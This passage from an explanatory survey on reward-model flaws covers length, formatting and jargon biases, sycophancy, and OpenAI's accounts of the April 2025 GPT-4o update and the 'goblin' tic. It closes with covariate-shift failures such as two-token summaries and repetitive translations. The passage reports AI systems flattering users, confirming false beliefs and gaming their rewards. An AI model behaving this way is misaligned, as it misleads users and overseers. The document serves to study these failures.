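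The choice of texts can also create accidental correlations. Most preference data now compares answers written by language models, and each family of models has a recognizable style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with scores from five reward models. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the style of particular language models. Correlations of that size would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked texts. Fein and colleagues point out that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models generated much of the public preference data. If one family's answers won more often because they were better, a reward model could learn to reward the family's phrasing as well.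 Fein and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

### Length

The best-documented correlation in preference-trained language models is between reward and length. In their survey, Wang and colleagues place verbosity in the most common class of reward hacking, in which training amplifies surface features that accompany high scores. Researchers had noticed for years that answers grew longer during reinforcement learning, but mostly treated this as a side effect of the PPO algorithm.

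In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from this training was just an increase in length. They trained Llama-7B, an early open-weight language model, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the preferred answer was the one it had been prompted to make better.

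| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

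To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, the researchers sorted outputs into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained. That estimate is shaky because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both models. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, but still only 15% of the gain remained.

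In another test, the researchers replaced the learned reward with one that rewarded the model only for approaching a target length. The win rates barely changed. But the judges were language models used in place of human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favor long answers themselves. The result casts doubt on both the learned rewards and the win rates that people had used to show such rewards worked.

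Even a small imbalance in the data can produce correlations this high, because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how large the effect is. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would be right only 55.7% of the time. If a reward model could detect only which of two answers was longer, the Bradley-Terry model would score the longer one only 0.23 points higher. But if the reward model has learned little else, even a preference this weak will account for most of the differences between its scores.

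Singhal and colleagues found signs that the reward model had learned to favor longer answers when they followed individual comparisons through training. In most comparisons, the model gave the two answers similar scores. Where it became confident, raters had usually preferred the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes came where raters had preferred the shorter one. When the researchers removed comparisons until raters preferred longer and shorter answers equally often, accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of that drop may have come from having less data.

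Later reward models depend on length much less. Fein and colleagues tested four recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. When each model scored 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length was 0.10. This is far below the 2023 results, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different texts.

The length bias has not disappeared, and in several models it has reversed. Fein and colleagues took school math problems and generated for each a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded. The DeBERTa model chose the short correct answer over the wrong one about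 as often as chance, but it usually chose the padded one. Several newer models preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

One recent reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, still tended to give longer texts higher scores across a broad set of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score. A positive correlation over mixed prompts is weak evidence of whether a reward model would prefer a padded answer to a shorter answer to the same question.

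### Lists, bold type and jargon

Formatting is even easier to produce than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such biases just by counting characters: line breaks for paragraphs, double asterisks for bold type, and exclamation marks for openings such as "Sure!".

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human judgments with reward model scores on pairs of answers meant to differ in only one such feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as list formatting or technical jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored them. All four models were trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork, so their results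 are not independent.

The reward models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time. Their choice differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of these pairs. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. Most of the models' preference for lists therefore reflects what raters prefer, although a generator that learns it may use lists where prose would be better.

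Jargon is a clearer case of an accidental correlation. In the Skywork sample, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the comparisons in which only one answer had it. When the researchers added jargon to an otherwise unchanged answer, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time, usually because the models scored the version with jargon higher and most people preferred the original. Technical words may reflect real knowledge of the subject in an ordinary answer, but inserting them afterwards adds no knowledge. Across five features, including jargon, length, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward model's preference.

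Very few examples can create a formatting bias if nothing else in the data contradicts them. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately false labels, as with the Sudoku grids ending in 7. In 0.7% of the training pairs, an answer in bold was labeled better than the identical answer without bold, and another 1.4% favored lists in the same way. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time.

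A bias in the ratings does not always reach the generator. *BA-DPO* (2026) examines MultiPref, a collection of human preferences in which annotators favored longer answers and answers with markdown formatting about equally. The log-odds were 0.99 for length and 0.98 for markdown, which correspond to winning about 73% of the time. The researchers trained language models on these preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates the generator directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Answers grew by 96 tokens, far more than the variation between runs, while markdown use changed by less than that variation, so the strength of the raters' preferences would not have predicted which feature would spread.

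### When length is a sign of quality

Raters may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, since a longer answer to an open question can cover more of what the person wanted to know. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize for, but they were troubled that training improved so little else.

Singhal and colleagues' length-only experiments suggest that word count alone did not determine which answers won. On WebGPT, the model trained to approach a target length won 56% of comparisons. Its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from the model trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48%. Training without the KL penalty produced 167 tokens and won 53%. They suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the easiest way to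 write more was to be more descriptive. If so, length was a somewhat useful reward as long as the model could increase it only by adding content.

Length mattered less on Stack. After the researchers balanced the lengths in the rating data, the trained model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens compared with 203), but the simulated judges still preferred them to the answers from standard training 57% of the time. The upvotes evidently contained other information about quality, which the reward model could use once length no longer predicted the preferred answer.

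Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition that makes the question more precise. Let $R$ be the true reward, $x$ the prompt, $\ell$ the length of the answer and $\phi$ a list of its other measured features. Length is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \phi, \ell] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \phi],$$

that is, if knowing the length does not change the expected quality once the prompt and the other features are known. In the math test by Fein and colleagues, length is irrelevant by design, because padding leaves a correct answer correct. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use the same kind of case to argue that a reward should not change at all when only the length of a solution does.

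For open questions, whether length counts as relevant depends on the other features in $\phi$. Length may add nothing if $\phi$ includes how much relevant information an answer contains, but if no one has measured that, length is a proxy for it and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features cause quality and which are only correlated with it. Treating length as pure noise can therefore do harm. In one of their experiments, a penalty on length shortened a model's answers but made it more overconfident and less accurate on factual questions.

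The definition also depends on which texts the expectation is taken over. Length can be a real sign of quality among answers whose writers had no reason to pad them, and stop being one once a generator is rewarded for length. The row without repeats in the Sudoku experiment lost its value in the same way. An ordinary held-out test would not detect the change, because in most of its pairs the shortcut picks the answer that raters preferred. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore tests reward models on pairs from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, in which the longer or more heavily formatted answer conflicts with the human preference. Such a set can show that a reward model relies on length or formatting, but its answers come from existing models, not from a generator trained against the reward model under test.

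## Agreement with users and creature words in deployed assistants

Researchers found most of the biases described so far by testing reward models or training generators in the laboratory. Two others appeared in a released assistant, ChatGPT, and OpenAI published its own accounts of how a reward had favored them. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update because it had made ChatGPT sycophantic. A year later, it explained why ChatGPT kept putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors.

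Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose someone asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think it can. Muscle cannot turn into fat, so an assistant that replies "you're basically right" is being sycophantic.

### What raters prefer when a user is wrong

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, tended to agree with users. A user's suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, which made the ratings a plausible cause but not a proven one.

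The researchers therefore looked at the ratings themselves. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted the model

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

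where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if they are level, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, but no single feature changed the odds much. The largest effects were about 6 percentage points, enough to raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points under the Bradley-Terry model. The preference for longer answers in WebGPT was almost exactly the same size. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so fitting a reward model to these choices pushes it toward both agreement and accuracy, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

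Sharma and colleagues then optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. One test used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, to compare the ordinary reward model with the same model prompted with a dialogue in which the user asked for truthful answers. The prompted version selected more truthful answers. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones better than its ordinary scores suggested.

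The regression does not check whether the user's claim was valid. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the validity of each user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The paper applied this method to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and to Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

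| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

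Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable answers weak, and argue that this undermines the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The preference looks stronger when pairs of equally agreeable answers are excluded. In the remaining pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is within the range that Singhal and colleagues found for longer answers, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

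The breakdown by validity suggests two ways a reward model could learn sycophancy. In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement mostly when the user's claim was valid. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general. That would be an accidental correlation, like those with length and jargon. In Chatbot Arena, voters clearly preferred agreement even with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, so a reward model that accurately reproduced their choices would be sycophantic.

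Such a difference may arise because ratings favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They reason that a rater who shares the misconception will see the correction as the mistake. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the comparison does not test it, because the three collections also differ in their instructions, prompts and models.

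### Scoring agreement against correction

Shapira and colleagues measured how reward models score the two kinds of answer. They started from trivia and general-knowledge questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to an answer already given. For each prompt they had a language model write 128 answers. A standing instruction told it to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the results. The reward gap for a prompt $x$ is

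$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{y \,\in\, \text{agreeing}} r(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{64}\sum_{y \,\in\, \text{correcting}} r(x,y).$$

A positive gap means that agreement earned more reward on average. The gap was positive for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

These reward models therefore favored correction more often than not. A reward model whose scores were unaffected by agreement would produce a positive gap on about half the prompts by chance. The result is still a problem for developers, because on about a third of the questions where a user is mistaken, the reward is higher for confirming the mistake.

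To test whether the gap predicts behavior, the researchers divided the prompts by its sign and applied best-of-N to a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained only by imitation. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often where the gap was positive and less often where it was negative. Part of this result was to be expected, since the reward model that measured the gap also selected the answers. However, the gap was measured on answers that one model was instructed to write, and the pattern still held for another model's ordinary answers. Shapira and colleagues also derive the same dependence mathematically for training with a KL penalty, and propose a penalty for agreement that would cancel it.

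They also found that a PPO-trained version of Llama was more sycophantic than the imitation-trained one. This is weaker evidence about the gaps, because the researchers used publicly released models and did not train either one on the reward models they had measured.

The main doubt about the 30 to 40% figure is that it may partly reflect style. The instruction for agreeing answers forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those answers were probably more confident and encouraging as well as less accurate. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident prose would show a positive gap even if agreement itself had no effect on the score. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue.

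### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

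OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably added to the shift, because such feedback sometimes favors agreement.

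An invented example shows how a change of weights could do this even if each signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.5 points below a correcting one, while user feedback scores it 1.5 points above. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the primary signal $1-w$, the combined gap is

$$-0.5(1-w) + 1.5w = 2w - 0.5.$$

At $w = 0.2$ the reward still favors correction by 0.1 points. At $w = 0.3$ it favors agreement by the same amount.

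OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no numbers that would let anyone check it. It does not give the weights or the rate of sycophancy before and after the update, and it does not describe a training run without the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Memory is a plausible contributor that does not involve reward. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

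The company's tests before release had mostly looked good, but none of the offline tests tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a model that agrees more will score better in a trial that counts those ratings. The held-out grids in the first Sudoku experiment had the same weakness, since they contained the same false labels as the training data.

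Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of positive results from users. It later called that the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the measured results look good.

It also promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training. This assumes that people who enjoy being agreed with today will regret it later. Neither post contains evidence on whether they do.

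### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

The creature words drew attention more slowly. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT's tone had become oddly familiar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that the check include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find alarming at the time. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), users reported phrases such as the explanation that "ovens are filthy little goblins".

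References to the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI investigated a second time and published its findings on April 29 in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The words clustered in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities. Its system prompt instructed the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other answer.

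So large a difference does not show that the reward was at fault. A request for playful language may be enough to bring out goblins in any model that has read fantasy novels, and OpenAI agrees that the prompt explains part of the effect. To look for a cause in training, the company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For the same task, some outputs contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and others did not. OpenAI prints no formula, but for a reward signal $r_k$ and a dataset $D$ of tasks, the comparison amounts to an uplift such as

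$$U_k(D) = \operatorname*{average}_{x \in D}\Big[\,\bar r_k(x, \text{with the word}) - \bar r_k(x, \text{without it})\Big],$$

where each $\bar r_k$ is the average score of the outputs of that kind. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others whatever the wording. If creature words were merely more common on easy tasks, a comparison across all outputs would make them look rewarded.

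The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. If the words had been irrelevant to the score, the expected figure would have been about 50%.

The calculation resembles the reward gap of Shapira and colleagues, with a creature word in place of agreement, and it has the same limitation. An output that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness, so the calculation cannot show whether the reward favored the word itself or the playfulness around it. Scoring the same answer with and without the goblin would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a test. Either could explain why the word spread, but the remedy would differ. If the reward favored playfulness, a correction limited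 to creature words would still allow another playful verbal habit to spread.

### How the habit left the personality behind

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, yet the words also became more common without it. The company found that as the rate of mentions rose during training with the prompt, it rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

The way language models compute probabilities could produce this pattern. A model assigns each possible next token a score $z$ and gives it a probability proportional to $e^z$. If training raises a rare word's score by $\delta$ in every context, the word's probability grows by a factor of about $e^\delta$ in each one, whatever its starting rate. A rise of 175% needs a $\delta$ of only about 1. The same parameters produce the answers with and without the prompt, so an update that rewards a word in one setting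 can easily raise its score in the other, unless something in training lowers it there.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the personality training. The parallel rise supports this, but a common cause, such as another reward that affected both kinds of sample, could also explain it. A second training run without the Nerdy reward could have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI does not mention one.

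The tic also spread through training on the model's own outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors a playful style and some of the favored outputs contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then select some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and the model becomes even more likely to produce the tic. Imitation raises the probability of every word in an example, including words unrelated to why someone chose it. It also passes the tic on to models that never receive the original reward.

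When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers are left out. The personality prompt cannot explain that increase, because GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reused examples, the reward, or both.

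### Remedies and missing numbers

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 used the creature words less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out examples containing the words. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, where employees had noticed the habit during testing. The instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. People found this line in the app before OpenAI explained it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

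The instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove it. Pang and colleagues suspected that banning a translation model's overused token would only lead the model to overuse another. The instruction's reference to "other animals or creatures" guards against the most obvious substitutes, but OpenAI gives no figures on how well the instruction worked or whether other tics replaced the creature words.

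OpenAI also gives no absolute rates for any model. If ChatGPT mentioned a goblin once in every 1,000 answers overall, the published shares would imply one mention in about 37 Nerdy answers and one in about 2,900 others. If the overall rate was a hundredth of that, most users would never have seen a goblin mentioned. A rise of 175% is compatible with both rates. For the 76.2% figure, OpenAI reports neither how many datasets it audited nor how much higher the creature-word outputs scored, and the percentage counts tiny and large uplifts equally.

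OpenAI also does not say how much of the increase came from each possible cause: the system prompt, the reward, transfer to other settings, and the reused examples. Nor does it explain how the Nerdy reward worked. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators who ranked the playful answers higher, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal designed to encourage the personality. That signal could have been a model fitted to ratings or a language model applying written criteria, and the error would have a different origin in each case.

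### A taste of the raters and a by-product of style

Wang and colleagues classify sycophancy, like verbosity, as a surface feature that training amplifies. Goblin mentions fit that description well, because nobody wanted them and other words could convey a nerdy manner just as well. Agreement fits it less well, because many raters do want it and it is often correct. A developer can remove a reward for creature words with very little loss, but removing every reward for agreement would produce an assistant that disputes true statements.

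The difference also makes sycophancy harder to detect. A program can count mentions of goblins, but counting sycophantic answers requires judging whether the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed seven categories of validity for this, and their grader still disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 8% of examples. Yet OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days and took months to trace the cause of the goblin mentions, presumably because a single answer that encourages a rash decision is more alarming than a single mention of a goblin.

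A typical reward model cannot detect that an assistant overuses a word, because it scores one answer at a time. An answer that mentions a goblin may deserve its score, and OpenAI says that a single one could be "harmless, even charming". The problem is the word's frequency across thousands of answers. Even perfectly accurate ratings of each answer could therefore produce a tiresome assistant. When an assistant confirms a false belief, however, the harm occurs within one conversation, and a reward model that recognized it could penalize it there.

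Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 20 attractive-sounding values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had a language model turn them into grading criteria. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B on criteria that either emphasized or suppressed a value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasized the value than when they suppressed it. The researchers had searched some 3,600 values for ones likely to have this effect, and values drawn at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, a developer who rewards a warm personality may get an assistant that confirms its users' mistakes, much as rewarding a nerdy personality led to more mentions of goblins.

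## Outputs the reward model was never trained to judge

A reward model can also fail on texts that its rating data doesn't cover. People usually rate texts from earlier systems or from the generator before reinforcement learning. The generator then changes with every update, and the reward model must score the new texts. This mismatch between rated and new texts, called covariate shift, can exist before training starts if the rating data comes from a different task or system. Reinforcement learning can also create the mismatch or make it worse.

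### How large the error can become

Let $D(x,y)$ be the probability of drawing source $x$ with text $y$ from the rating data, and $\pi(x,y)$ the probability of meeting the same pair while training the generator. Covariate shift means that

$$D(x,y) \neq \pi(x,y) \quad \text{while} \quad P_D(\text{rating} \mid x,y) = P_\pi(\text{rating} \mid x,y).$$

The mix of texts changes, but people would still give any particular text the same rating.

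Now let $\varepsilon(x,y) \geq 0$ be the size of the reward model's error on one text. A held-out test estimates the average of $\varepsilon$ over $D$, but training depends on its average over $\pi$. Multiplying and dividing by $D$ connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon] = \sum_{x,y} D(x,y)\,\frac{\pi(x,y)}{D(x,y)}\,\varepsilon(x,y) \;\leq\; W\,\mathbb{E}_D[\varepsilon], \qquad W = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(x,y)}{D(x,y)}.$$

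The average error on the generator's texts can be up to $W$ times the average error on the rating data. It reaches that limit if all the errors fall on the texts with the largest ratio. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the rating data, and all its mistakes are on one kind of text that makes up 0.2% of that data, so it misjudges half of those texts. If such texts make up 60% of the generator's output, the error rate there is 30%, or 300 times the rate on the rating data.

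The derivation assumes that $D$ is positive wherever $\pi$ is. If a share $m$ of the generator's output consists of texts with $D(x,y) = 0$, the best available bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon] \;\leq\; W\,\mathbb{E}_D[\varepsilon] + m\,\varepsilon_{\max},$$

where $W$ is now the largest ratio among the covered texts and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest possible error. A better held-out result cannot reduce the last term, because no held-out text comes from the uncovered region. A classifier's error cannot exceed 1, but for a reward with no upper limit there is no bound at all.

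For text, $W$ is nearly always enormous. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the generator is 10% more likely than the source of the rated texts to choose each token, the ratio for a text of 100 tokens is $1.1^{100}$, or almost 14,000.

The bound describes a worst case, though. Neural networks often score unfamiliar texts sensibly, because those texts share words and structure with familiar ones. The bound shows only that held-out accuracy guarantees very little once the generator's texts differ from the rated ones, so experiments are needed to find out whether the errors actually occur.

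### Sudoku grids with an unfamiliar ending

In the third version of their Sudoku task, Pang and colleagues used 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all correctly labeled and all ending in 1. They made the invalid ones by swapping cells of valid grids between 1 and 20 times. The classifier was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids, which also ended in 1. When tested on other invalid grids, it accepted 1 of 1,000 that ended in 1 and 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit.

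The last cell held the same digit in every rated grid, so training did not determine how the classifier would respond to any other digit there. The figure of 659 is therefore partly due to chance. A second classifier with the same accuracy might have accepted far fewer such grids, or nearly all of them, and Pang and colleagues report results for only one classifier.

During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the completed grids were valid. The paper does not report how many grids ended in a digit other than 1, but those probably earned most of the reward for invalid grids, since the classifier rejected almost every invalid grid that ended in the familiar 1. The generator also seems to have learned to produce grids that the classifier was especially likely to accept, because the average reward would have been at most about 0.69 if the classifier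 had accepted only 65.9% of the invalid grids.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused the shift. Ordinary Sudoku grids end in each digit equally often. If the prompts came from ordinary grids, as in the basic task, the right answer to eight prompts in nine had an ending that the reward model was not trained on, so even a perfect generator would have received unreliable scores from the first update. The experiment is good evidence that gaps in a reward model's training data can make its scores unreliable, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning moves a generator toward outputs in those gaps.

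### Two-token summaries

In the AgreeSum task, a generator reads several articles and must write a summary that is faithful to all of them, so each article has to support everything the summary states. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgments of faithfulness and used it as the reward. It was 79% accurate on held-out pairs of articles and summaries. The shortest summary in the rating data had 7 tokens, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most 2 tokens.

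Pang and colleagues present this as covariate shift, because nobody had rated such short summaries. But the classifier may not have been wrong about them. A summary that states almost nothing can hardly contradict the article, and the researchers concede that these near-empty summaries are arguably faithful. If raters had judged a few thousand of them for faithfulness alone, they might have approved most of them, and training would still have rewarded the generator for producing them.

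The rating data therefore had two gaps. It contained no very short summaries, and annotators had judged only whether summaries were faithful, not whether they were informative. More faithfulness ratings would fill only the first gap.

### Repetition in long translations

Pang and colleagues' other real-world case uses BLEURT, a learned metric that scores a translation by comparing it with a human one. Its developers trained it on expert ratings from the WMT translation competitions. The researchers trained a German-to-English translation model with a small version of BLEURT as the reward, and the model's average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5.

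They then looked at sources of more than 180 tokens, where the translations became more and more repetitive as training went on. They measured repetition as the share of 3-grams (runs of three tokens) that had already occurred in the text. Their worked example is the sequence

$$\texttt{a b c e d c e d c d}.$$

It contains eight 3-grams, and two of them, "c e d" and "e d c", repeat earlier ones, which gives $2/8 = 25\%$. The paper gives $2/5 = 40\%$ because it divides by only the last five 3-grams, and it does not explain why. This matters little when comparing texts measured the same way, but a reported value of 0.4 may not mean that 40% of a text's 3-grams are repeats.

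Human translations of these long sources averaged 0.12 on this measure of repetition, and 93% of them were below 0.2. In BLEURT's rating data, only 58 of 247,157 translations exceeded 0.4, and only about 25 were longer than 180 tokens, so BLEURT had almost no examples from which to learn that long, repetitive translations are bad. During the first 45,000 training steps, translations with repetition above 0.4 received an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those below 0.2. Repetition increased even with a large $\beta$.

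The near-equal averages do not prove that repetition had no effect on BLEURT scores. Scores and repetition both rose during training, so the repetitive translations probably came, on average, from a later and otherwise better version of the translator. Repetition might have lowered their scores while other improvements raised them. Scoring the same translation with and without a repeated passage would isolate the effect of repetition. Still, any penalty was too small to keep repetition from becoming more common during training.

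The damage may also have been limited to a small part of the task. Long sources were rare in the translator's training data too, and most of the rise in the overall score came from shorter sentences, whose translations may really have improved. Pang and colleagues report no human ratings that would settle this.

### A hotel review as the translation of everything

A larger version of BLEURT failed much more visibly. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models on six metrics in turn. They used minimum risk training, in which the model generates 12 candidate translations of a sentence, the metric scores each one, and the update shifts probability toward the higher-scoring candidates. Like reinforcement learning, this raises the expected score, but it uses the model's most probable outputs instead of random samples.

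An English-to-German translation model trained to maximize its BLEURT score began to translate unrelated sentences as the same German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and obliging staff. Of the 3,003 test sentences, 689 received one version of the review and 386 received another that differed by a single capital letter, so these two versions made up more than a third of the output. The distribution of outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as about 96 equally common sentences would have. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the same as 3,003 different sentences would have.

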